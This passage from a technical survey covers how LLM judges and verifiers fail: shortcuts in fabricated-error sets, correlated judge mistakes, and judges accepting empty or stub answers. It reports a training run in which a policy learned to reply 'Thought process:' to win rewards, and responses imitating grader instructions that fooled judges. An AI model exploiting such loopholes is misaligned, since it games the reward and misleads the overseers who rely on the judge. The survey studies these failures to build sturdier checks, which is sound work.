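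| Correct reasoning from the dataset | 2.173 (11%) | 0.715 (49%) |

The original model would have been very unlikely to write the synthetic errors, but it was almost as unlikely to write the correct reasoning, which also came from elsewhere. Most of the gap between the two kinds of error therefore seems to reflect who wrote the text rather than what was wrong with it, since a model generally assigns high probability to its own writing. Fine-tuning on correct reasoning in the dataset's style supports this interpretation, because it narrowed the gap from 1.743 to 0.333 although the errors had not changed.

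People who listened to the recordings considered 77% of the synthetic errors believable confusions, though two annotators agreed on the same item only 66% of the time. The study shows that synthetic errors can differ from natural ones in how they are written, so a judge could react to the writing rather than the truth. But no judge graded either kind of error, so the study doesn't show that synthetic errors are easier to catch. The finding also comes from long reasoning about audio, and a short factual answer has much less room for style.

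### Length, style and other surface marks

Length is a conspicuous mark of this kind in *HaluEval*, the large set of fabricated answers from 2023. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the set's fabricated answers to questions average 66 characters and its correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the fabricated ones, so a rule that accepts every answer under 25 characters would have a balanced accuracy of about 92.5% without using the questions. ChatGPT was right far less often, even though it was given the questions.

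The limit of about five extra words in *HaluEval*'s instructions did little to prevent this, because five English words are roughly 30 characters long, twice the length of the average correct answer. *Chainpoll* left *HaluEval* out of its tests because success on it would not carry over to natural errors.

The same pattern appears in finance. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about company filings, each with one faithful and one hallucinated answer. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers had at least 55 words, while half of the faithful ones had 25 or fewer. Digits were a much weaker clue, appearing in 71.1% of the hallucinated answers and 66.9% of the faithful ones.

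Length helps somewhat in identifying models' natural errors, as well as fabricated ones. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), length alone scored 0.67 on average at detecting a Llama model's errors on three question sets, while the best of five dedicated methods scored 0.78. A judge that rates long answers lower may therefore do slightly better than chance on natural errors, but much less well than on *HaluEval*.

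A judge trained on fabricated answers can also learn subtler cues, such as the habits of the model that wrote them. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) found that detectors trained and tested on one model's fabrications had average F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.96 on three datasets. Models given only a prompt and a few examples averaged 0.613. Training on a mixture of fabrications from different models, while keeping the total number of examples the same, lowered the score from 0.938 to 0.912. The researchers conclude that each model's fabrications have their own distribution. Some of the trained detectors' advantage may therefore have come from recognizing the habits of the model that wrote the fabrications.

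The evidence is mixed. *HalluPeer* (2026) trains detectors to find false statements in reviews of scientific papers, using errors inserted by a Qwen model. When Mistral and Llama models inserted the errors in the test set instead, F1 on the basic detection task shifted by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the detectors evidently did not depend on Qwen's style. However, all three models followed the same instructions and list of error types, so any pattern the instructions produced would have appeared in every set.

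A surface mark, such as wordiness, could explain the example judge's score. If 400 of the 500 fabricated answers were noticeably wordy, the judge could have rejected all of those for their style and accepted 20 of the other 100. Its overall false positive rate would be 4%, but its rate on answers without the mark would be 20%. If natural errors have no such mark, the judge would accept 20% of them.

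### Testing the candidate answer by itself

You can check whether a verification set has marks of this kind by training a classifier to predict the labels from the candidate answers, without the questions or references. The classifier is tested on different questions from the ones it was trained on, so that it can't rely on memorized answers. On a balanced set it should score about 50%, because without the question there is usually no way to know whether "1912" is correct. A score of 90% would mean that the classifier can usually tell the label from the form of the answer.

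*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing any detector that reads a model's internal state with naive classifiers built on features of the training set. It also recommends tuning the detector on one dataset and evaluating it on another.

The classifier should be simple, because a large language model could reject "The capital of France is London" on factual grounds, which would not indicate a fault in the set. Word count, punctuation and a few common phrases are enough to begin with. Even then, a high score proves only that a shortcut exists. To test whether the judge uses it, you can compare the judge's error rate on fabricated answers that the classifier labeled fabricated with its rate on those that the classifier labeled correct. In the example above, the two rates would be 0% and 20%.

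Some designs remove the shortcut by using the same text as both a correct and a wrong answer. *Judging Against the Reference*, the study with the goalkeepers, paired each candidate once with a reference it matched and once with one it contradicted. A classifier that sees only the candidates can't beat 50% on this data. Using the correct answer to one question as the wrong answer to another has much the same effect. A reference-based judge can also rely less on surface marks because it can compare the candidate with the reference, but the tests with false references showed that judges don't always do this.

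Surface faults can also make a good judge score poorly. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) asked language models to write true and false statements in Turkish, then had judges pick the true one from each pair. One judge, GLM, was right about 64% of the time, compared with 96% on English pairs from *HaluEval*. The gap appeared in samples of 50 and 500. Ballı proposed that it came from how the judge processes Turkish, and an experiment that switched the model writing the statements seemed to confirm this.

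The real cause was a setting that limited outputs to five tokens. This was enough for a verdict of "A" or "B", but the program also applied the limit to one of the models writing the false statements, so that model's statements broke off after a few words. When Ballı raised the limit, the gap disappeared. The statistical checks had all missed the fault because they examined only the judges' verdicts, and Ballı found it by reading the statements.

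Altering a correct answer by a fixed rule makes this sort of fault easier to catch. In a second test, Ballı took 50 sentences, changed a number in 30 and deliberately left the other 20 unchanged. A program that compared each sentence with its original identified all 20. The comparison only shows whether the text has changed, so it would not detect an altered answer that was also correct.

### Labels that share the judge's mistakes

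Another advantage of altering a correct answer is that the label doesn't depend on any model's judgment, unless the test's builders use language models to confirm the labels or choose which candidates to keep. If those models make the same mistakes as the judge, the test will count some of the judge's errors as correct verdicts.

The size of the effect depends on how many mistakes the judge and the labeling model share. The judge in the earlier example accepts 180 of 900 natural errors. If a second model that also accepts 180 of them supplies the labels, it will label those 180 "correct" and the other 720 "wrong". If the two models err independently, the judge will accept 144 of the 720, and the measured false positive rate will match the true rate of 20%. If they share half of their mistakes, the judge will accept 90 of the 720, and the measured rate will be 12.5%. If they make exactly the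 same mistakes, the measured rate will be zero.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far judges' mistakes overlap. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they had to say whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors, which averaged 0.391. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is

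k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. The divisor is the design effect that also applies to several answers to one question. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened with fewer than one pair. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges had made independent errors at the same individual rates, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

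Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. The average correlation between models from different families was 0.389, compared with about 0.436 within a family, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.603. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

The task may explain part of this. Whether one sentence implies another is often debatable, and a judge that disagrees with the majority of 100 people is not necessarily wrong. But on pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a set of RewardBench response pairs, where the judges picked the better response, it was worth 1.99. Kohli did not test judges that compare an answer with a reference, and sharing a reference could make their errors rarer or more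 alike.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker version of the same effect. Their ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, the ones builders would naturally choose to check labels. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

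*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to contradict this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked AI agents' work against lists of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The researchers conclude that strong judges are not interchangeable.

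However, errors can be correlated even when the overlap is low. If two judges each err independently on 20% of items, both will be wrong on 4% and at least one will be wrong on 36%, an overlap of 11%. If each errs on 30%, the overlap expected by chance is 18%. Overlaps of 16% and 21% could therefore mean a moderate correlation or none, depending on how often the judges were wrong.

### When the label answers a different question

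An accurate label can also fail to match the judge's task. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted errors in source documents instead of in answers. One question asked how Caitlin Clark's first season affected WNBA attendance. A language model changed the 48% increase reported in the original passage to 35%. Three other models answered the questions using the altered passages, then judged every answer against the original passages. The main analysis covers 275 questions.

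This design avoids most of the surface marks described above. The answering model's task is to answer correctly, so it writes "35%" in the same style in which it would have written "48%". The judges caught the error in 84.6% of their verdicts on answers that followed the altered passage. They were no more lenient toward errors in their own answers than in other models' answers.

The judges flagged answers 209 times when, according to the automatic label, the answer had not adopted the planted error. These flags counted as false alarms, equivalent to rejecting a correct answer. But 176 of them were for answers that had reported a conflict between the passages or declined to respond. The judges flagged 90.2% of cases where the answer reported a conflict and 34.6% of cases where it refused.

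A human reviewer checked 25 of the apparent false alarms and found that none was clearly a judge's mistake. In 22 cases the answer contained some other error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. For example, an answer about lease accounting had avoided the planted claim but credited the American securities regulator with a rule that the source attributes to a different body. The label recorded whether the answer had adopted the planted error, but the judges were told to report any error.

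With 25 cases and one reviewer, up to about 12% of such alarms could still be genuine. Selvam and Ghosh also chose the cases to explain the disagreement, so the sample can't be used to estimate an overall rate. The same mismatch can occur in any set of fabricated answers whose labels record only the builder's change, especially if the answers are long enough to contain other mistakes.

### When a stronger model writes the answers

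Even a test with natural errors and accurate labels measures only how well the judge performs on the models that wrote those errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined what happens when the answering model changes. They had 15 models, from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, each answer questions and judge the others' answers. The questions included 2,347 mathematics problems, and the judges saw no reference answers.

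The judges recognized correct answers fairly reliably whichever model wrote them, but they were much worse at rejecting wrong answers from stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so the questions did not cause this difference.

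Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing in the solution looks wrong. When they had a separate judge look for surface-level errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions.

Judges also tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, which works only if they can solve it. Harder problems therefore mainly made judges worse at recognizing correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in the same study rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on the hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

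Mislabelled answers could account for some of the fall from 68% to 17%. A strong model gets few answers wrong, so any correct answers that the grading program marks as wrong make up a larger share of the model's supposed errors. Zhou and colleagues used a language-model judge alongside the program to reduce such mistakes. They also found the same trend in multiple-choice questions, where answers are much easier to check, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

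The effect distorts comparisons between models. Suppose the example judge accepts 4% of an older model's errors and 20% of a newer model's, and that both models get 10% of answers right. Their pass rates would be 13.2% and 27.6%, and the standard correction would adjust these to 10.0% and 25.7%. The newer model would appear to have improved by more than 15 points, even though only its wrong answers had become more convincing.

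A reference answer should weaken the effect considerably. If the reference is 34 and the response concludes that the answer is 42, the judge can reject it without being able to solve the problem or find the overlooked case, however persuasive the reasoning is. The comparison can still go wrong, because stronger models' answers are often harder to match to the reference, and a judge may still trust a convincing argument over the reference.

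Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and the closest measurements cover only part of it. Yan and colleagues tested judges with and without the reference, but pooled answers from 22 models. Huang and colleagues compared weaker and stronger answering models with a reference available, but only for rule-based checkers. Neither group reports a generative judge's false positive rate separately for weak and strong models, so the size of the remaining effect is unknown. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs, which leaves the same gap for a policy whose answers change during training.

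### What fabricated answers can still do

Fabricated answers can still expose faults in a judge. A judge that accepts "Highway 70" when the reference is "Highway 60" has a fault, whether or not models often make that mistake. So does the checker that accepted off-by-one answers when the reference was large. Poor results are therefore more informative than good ones, as long as somebody has read the test items and ruled out a fault in them like the five-token limit.

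Fabrication may also be the only practical way to get enough examples of a rare error. *HalluPeer* found 20 genuine hallucinations in 1,161 reviews of scientific papers. At that rate, finding 500 would have required reading about 29,000 reviews. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) makes the same argument for synthetic errors in general. It agrees that natural errors are more valuable, but points out that software developers routinely write artificial test cases for situations they have not yet seen.

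Natural errors also cover a limited range. Kim and colleagues obtained 4,100 usable examples from 50,000 questions by sampling the model's own errors, and 31,400 by synthesizing errors. A second round of sampling produced 4,300 more, but 1,800 of these repeated questions from the first. The researchers also worried that errors from one model would reflect only that model's weaknesses, which is a problem for a judge that will have to grade that model's successor.

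Some direct evidence suggests that skill at finding fabricated errors carries over to real ones. A detector from *HalluPeer* trained only on fabricated errors found all 20 real ones. With so few cases, it could still miss up to about 14% of real errors, at 95% confidence. It also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without a hallucination, or roughly 250, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

Fabricated sets are most useful when builders report results by type of error. Suppose the example judge accepts 4% of answers with a wrong number or name, and 44% of answers that leave out part of a list. If 60% of a model's natural errors are of the first type and 40% are of the second, the false positive rate in use will be 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 44%, or 20%. Builders can measure the rate for each type on the fabricated set and estimate the proportions from a modest sample of natural errors. This calculation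 assumes that fabricated and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to detect.

A sample of natural errors can also test the overall rate. If 10% of a model's answers are correct, people would have to grade about 111 of them to find 100 wrong ones. The judge would accept about 20 of those 100, with a 95% interval from roughly 12% to 28%, which clearly rules out the 4% from the fabricated set. But the sample is too small to correct the pass rate well, since with that interval the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 18%. Counting the correct answers among the 111 would give a better estimate, of about 4% to 16%.

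*OptArgus* (2026) uses both inserted errors and natural attempts to test a system that checks AI-written mathematical models of planning and scheduling-type problems. The test draws on 484 problems with certified solutions. One part uses the clean solutions, another uses solutions with a single known error inserted, and a third uses 6,292 attempts by 13 AI models, each of which tried all 484 problems. Reviewers compared each attempt with the certified solution. The inserted errors show which mistakes the system can locate, and the natural attempts test it on the mix of output that AI models actually produce.

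People also need to read some of the items. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each source of generated answers before calculating anything, and reporting their lengths and the share that are defective. This is enough to find a gross fault, but if one item in ten is defective, a reader of 20 items has a 12% chance of missing them all. Wrong labels are also harder to spot than broken sentences, and catching them takes larger samples and repeated rounds. Zhu and Kang, for example, inspected batches of 100 until one contained no errors.

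## Why judges accept responses that contain no answer

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer far more often than they accept plausible wrong answers. Such a response may be blank, a single punctuation mark, or a phrase that introduces a solution and then stops, such as "Thought process:". A judge can compare a fabricated answer or a natural error with the reference, such as Highway 70 with Highway 60, but a response with no answer gives it nothing to compare. It is surprising that any judge accepts these responses, especially one that can see the reference.

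A test set of plausible wrong answers can't show whether a judge accepts responses that contain no answer, because it includes none. A set of naturally occurring errors usually can't either, because such responses are rare. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled 174,760 responses to mathematics problems from a small Qwen model. Only 19 consisted of symbols, empty phrases or other text with no answer in it. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

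Adding a few content-free responses to an existing set doesn't help much unless the builder reports them separately. If the judge in the 500-and-500 test also graded ten of them and accepted all ten, its overall false positive rate would rise only from 4% to 5.9%.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a grader's results on wrong and empty answers separately. The grader was a language model given the question, the reference answer, and instructions to reject placeholders and refusals. On 473 constructed cases, it accepted every correct answer and rejected all 176 wrong ones. Its only mistakes were accepting three of the 100 empty answers.

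### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run went wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's responses soon shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. When the researchers later gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it replied "Thought Process:" to 94% of them and used similar openings for nearly all the rest. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses, so anyone who saw only its verdicts would have thought the model was answering most questions correctly.

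To find out whether other judges had the same weakness, the researchers chose ten content-free responses. Four were blanks or punctuation marks, and six were opening words or phrases in four languages. Each judge graded all ten against every question from five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, a collection of AIME competition problems, and two sets of general questions, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning. Each judge gave about 182,000 verdicts, and every acceptance counted as a false positive.

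The table compares the results with the same judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues' set of real model answers.

| Judge | Content-free responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
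| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

LLaMA3-70B scored 92.5% accuracy on VerifyBench, where half the answers are wrong, so it accepted at most 15% of the wrong answers, even if all its errors were false positives. It accepted content-free responses more than five times as often. Agreement with human graders did not reveal this weakness either. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders and GPT-4o had 0.90, but the rates at which they accepted content-free responses differ by more than 50 points in the table.

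The averages also hide large differences between responses and between datasets. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted one punctuation mark 0.3% of the time and one opening phrase 53.6% of the time. It accepted 21.5% of content-free responses on GSM8K and 3.6% on the hard AIME problems, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. Testing either model with one phrase on one dataset could therefore give a misleading estimate of how often it accepts such responses.

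### Judges with and without written reasoning

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of responses on fewer questions. They paired each of 471 mathematics problems with one response from each of 13 kinds, for a total of 6,123 pairs. Some kinds were meaningless, such as symbols and random characters. Others claimed to be correct without giving an answer, or imitated instructions to the grader.

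| Judge | Trained to check answers | Responses accepted, average of 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | No | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | 18.8% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 7.7% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | 0.1% |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | 0.4% |

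The researchers made their own judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, by fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 judgements that the model had written itself and that matched GPT-4o's verdicts. Fine-tuning raised its precision on real answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it also raised the judge's acceptance rate for responses with no answer from 12.3% to 18.8%. The judge accepted random characters half as often as before, while its acceptance rate for text that imitated a system message rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. The training data contained neither kind of response, because all the answers in it came from a model that was trying to solve the problem.

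Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the robustness of xVerify, a discriminative verifier that writes no reasoning. One is that when a judge writes out its reasoning before deciding, a misleading phrase in the response can distort that reasoning and, through it, the verdict. The other is that training only on right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a model to ignore features that don't affect correctness, while a model that learns to write whole explanations may also pick up irrelevant cues.

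Neither explanation has had a clean test. xVerify and the other trained judges differ in their training data and prompts as well as in whether they write reasoning. To test the first explanation, you could give one judge the same items twice, once asking for only a verdict and once asking for reasoning before the verdict. To test the second, you could train two copies of one model on the same answers and labels, one to output only verdicts and the other to write its reasoning first.

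Some of Zhao and colleagues' results come close to the first test. In their main experiment, the general-purpose judges could reply only YES or NO, so they wrote no reasoning, yet LLaMA3-70B still accepted 80.6% of the responses that contained no answer. Written reasoning therefore can't be the only cause. The researchers then asked four judges to reason first and took the majority verdict of five attempts. Qwen2.5-7B's average acceptance rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, as the first explanation predicts, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. On AIME, LLaMA3-8B's rate fell from 82.0% to about 8%. Because this experiment added both reasoning and voting, it can't separate their effects, but it does show that reasoning neither always helps nor always hurts.

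The second explanation has some support from Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter judge that an earlier team trained to output only YES or NO. It accepted 1.1% of Zhao and colleagues' content-free responses. It would also count as discriminative under Huang and colleagues' definition.

### Two models from 2026

GPT-4o, o1 and LLaMA3 are old models, so their rates are now mainly of historical interest. In a newer audit, published in November 2026, Lyu and colleagues used the same 471 problems but chose one fixed response for each of 14 kinds. They kept Huang and colleagues' 13 kinds and added opening phrases as the 14th.

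Two of the judges were Qwen models released in 2026, run with the same prompt and settings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7% of the problems, an opening phrase on 3.2%, and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the opening phrase on 1.5% and a single word on 0.4%, and never accepted any of the other 12 responses. So at least one recent model still has the weakness, but it isn't inevitable in language-model judges. A developer can't tell whether a new model has it without testing. The audit covered only open-weight models, so it doesn't show how current proprietary ones behave.

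Lyu and colleagues also tested six of their judges on 1,000 ordinary answers, half of them correct, from the policy they planned to train. Qwen2.5-7B had a balanced accuracy of 98.7%, yet it accepted the opening phrase on 86% of the problems and the brace on 69%. xVerify-0.5B had almost the same balanced accuracy, 98.5%, but accepted each answerless response on at most 0.4% of the problems.

In Huang and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 8.3% of symbols. One likely reason for the difference is that Huang and colleagues drew at random from several symbols and reported the average, while Lyu and colleagues tested only the brace. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for a single response could differ from the average for its kind by as much as 67 percentage points. A judge with a low average can therefore still accept one particular response most of the time.

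### What the judge may be grading instead

A judge that accepts a blank response must be basing its verdict on something else. It may solve the question itself, find that its solution matches the reference, and output YES. Or it may treat the reference as the response and compare the reference with itself. Thakur and colleagues suspected the second explanation when their judges accepted one-word answers.

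In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues reported that the largest models sometimes solved the question themselves. In the revised version, they report seeing Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally and other models only rarely, and they present self-solving in large models as a hypothesis.

They tested the hypothesis by removing the question from the prompt, since a judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-72B then accepted the ten content-free responses.

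| Dataset | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The drop on the first four datasets fits the hypothesis, but self-solving can't explain the 50.1% that remained on NaturalReasoning. Removing the question also shortens the prompt, which may make it more obvious that the response is empty.

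The same change may explain why Huang and colleagues measured only 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 66.8% in Zhao and colleagues' main test. Huang and colleagues left the question out when they tested models not trained as judges. Their prompt also told those models to reject nonsensical answers, and they used different responses.

Other results are hard to reconcile with self-solving. LLaMA3-8B accepted 82.0% of content-free responses on AIME, although a model of its size and age could solve few of those problems. Lyu and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for both 2026 models and for Qwen2.5-7B, so Qwen3.6 accepted the brace on 84.7% of problems without being shown them. Qwen2.5-7B accepted the opening phrase 86% of the time in that setup, but Zhao and colleagues, who also tested it without the question, found that it accepted the phrase on at most 12.1% of problems in any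 of the three mathematics sets. The two prompts were worded differently and asked for the verdict in different forms, so leaving out the question is not a dependable remedy even for one model. It is also impractical when the judge needs the question to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the judge seems to have graded the reference answer instead of the response. The problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference was 0.3, and the policy's response was a single opening brace. In its reasoning, R1-Distill-Verifier described the response as "a set containing a single element, which is 0.3" and accepted it. It apparently read the brace as the start of a set and filled in the reference. The same error might explain why Qwen3.6 accepted a brace so often and an opening phrase so rarely, but Lyu and colleagues did not examine the cause.

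In another example, R1-Distill-Verifier copied a long string of random characters and then declared it equivalent to 2039191, with no comparison in between. Neither explanation fits this well. A judge's written reasoning may also not be the real cause of its verdict, so such examples can only suggest an explanation.

Giving judges a false reference would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the reference for the question about Ali's money were 72 instead of the correct 71, and the response were "Thought process:". A judge that solves the question gets 71, which doesn't match the reference, and should output NO. A judge that mistakes the reference for the response compares 72 with itself and should output YES. Lee and colleagues used false references to test judges on real answers, but none of these three studies paired false references with content-free responses.

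### Larger models

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5. On every dataset, the false positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

They suggest a different mechanism for each stage. The smallest model compares characters and rejects anything that looks different. The next two recognise loose similarities but can't check them, so they accept too much. The middle-sized models compare carefully, and the largest models solve the question themselves. All of this is conjecture, and only the explanation for the largest models has been tested at all.

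The smallest model's low rate is not an advantage, because the model could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. It scored 55.2% on VerifyBench, where guessing gives 50%.

Huang and colleagues' results for the same family show no second rise. The average across their 13 kinds was 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.2% at 14 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. These judges didn't see the question, so the difference is consistent with the largest models solving the question themselves when they can see it. But the pattern may not apply outside this family. LLaMA3's rates were similar at both sizes, 76.9% at 8 billion and 80.6% at 70 billion, and the two Qwen models from 2026 had very different rates despite roughly similar total sizes. Zhao and colleagues recommend medium-sized judges, but they base this on one family from 2024.

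### Training a judge to reject them

To remedy this failure, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge called Master-RM on examples of it. They started with the 160,000 examples used for Multi-sub RM, which were real model responses labelled by Qwen2.5-72B. They then had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as incorrect. A typical one says that to solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median and average of the donations. They made sure that none of the ten test responses was among these sentences.

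The table compares three judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Judge | Training examples | Content-free responses accepted, five datasets | On NaturalReasoning alone | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 12.6% | 15.2% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 | 1.1% | 5.2% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM | 160,000 + 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 94.5% | 84.4% |

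Adding the 20,000 truncated responses hardly changed the judge's accuracy on real answers, so they did not make it reject everything. But most of the improvement in robustness came before they were added. Multi-sub RM already accepted only 1.1% of responses that contain no answer, perhaps partly because it used a different prompt from the untrained model. On four of the five datasets it accepted 0.1% or less, which left almost nothing to improve. The evidence that the truncated responses help therefore comes almost entirely from NaturalReasoning, where the average acceptance rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

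Qwen2.5-72B labelled the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM, although it accepts two thirds of content-free responses. Multi-sub RM did not learn to do the same, probably because few of its training responses were content-free. If many had been, Qwen2.5-72B would have labelled a lot of them as correct.

Master-RM's training also helps it reject some responses unlike its training examples. The truncated responses it was trained on were whole sentences about a particular problem, yet it accepted a blank only 0.1% of the time on NaturalReasoning, compared with 11.5% for Multi-sub RM. But a version with 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data, still accepted 3.6% on NaturalReasoning. All ten test responses were short and contained no claim about the answer. Zhao and colleagues did not test Master-RM on long random text, assertions that the answer is correct, or imitation instructions,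 all of which fooled some of the judges Huang and colleagues tested. They left for future work phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a final check.

Automated searches can find more responses of this kind, so a judge that rejects every item on a published list may still accept others.

A program can handle the simplest cases before the judge sees them. The software in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* marks every empty answer incorrect, so the grader's three mistakes on blanks could not affect the results. Lyu and colleagues wrote detectors for their 14 kinds of response and ran them on 12,500 genuine solutions to mathematics problems with no false alarms. Such a program recognises only the kinds it was written to detect. It is also harder to write outside mathematics, where a single word that is meaningless as the solution to an equation may correctly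 answer a true-or-false question.

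## What happens when the judge is the training reward

The answers in a verification set are fixed, but during training the policy produces more of whatever the judge rewards, so the judge's false positive rate can rise even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge accepts 4% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of responses that consist only of "Thought process:". If 1% of the policy's wrong responses take that form at the start, the judge's false positive rate is 4.9%. If that share grows to 94%, roughly where Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run ended, the rate rises to 85%.

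A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses can predict the result of training only if the policy doesn't learn to produce responses the judge gets wrong. When the judge's errors are random, the policy can't learn to exploit them, so the judge's error rates determine its effect on training.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out this effect for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common algorithm for this kind of training. It compares each response's reward r with the group's average, as in the earlier example of eight responses, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

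A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the judge accepts two of the eight responses, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.433, so each accepted response has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected response has an advantage of −0.58.

Now suppose the judge accepts each correct response with probability TPR and each wrong one with probability FPR, whatever the response looks like. A correct response earns TPR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. Subtracting the group mean lowers both by the same amount, so the difference between them is still TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses:

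gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts, and the formula assumes large groups. If 10% of the policy's responses are correct, a perfect judge gives a gap of 1/0.3, or 3.33. The judge from the 500-and-500 test, with a J of 0.92, gives 2.72. If that judge accepted 20% of natural errors instead of 4%, J would fall to 0.76 and the gap to 1.70, about half the perfect judge's. Training would still shift the policy toward correct responses, but more slowly.

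Rad and colleagues put this gap into a simplified model of training. If p is the share of wrong responses and η is the learning rate, then

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, however small, p falls towards zero. When J is zero, p doesn't change on average, and when J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate. The last factor makes learning slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A policy that never produces a correct response can't improve, because training has no correct responses to reinforce.

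To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen to write Python programs. They ran each program against unit tests and then changed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, Qwen solved about 12.8% of the 594 test problems on its first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

| J | Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | Solved after training |
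|---|---|---|---|
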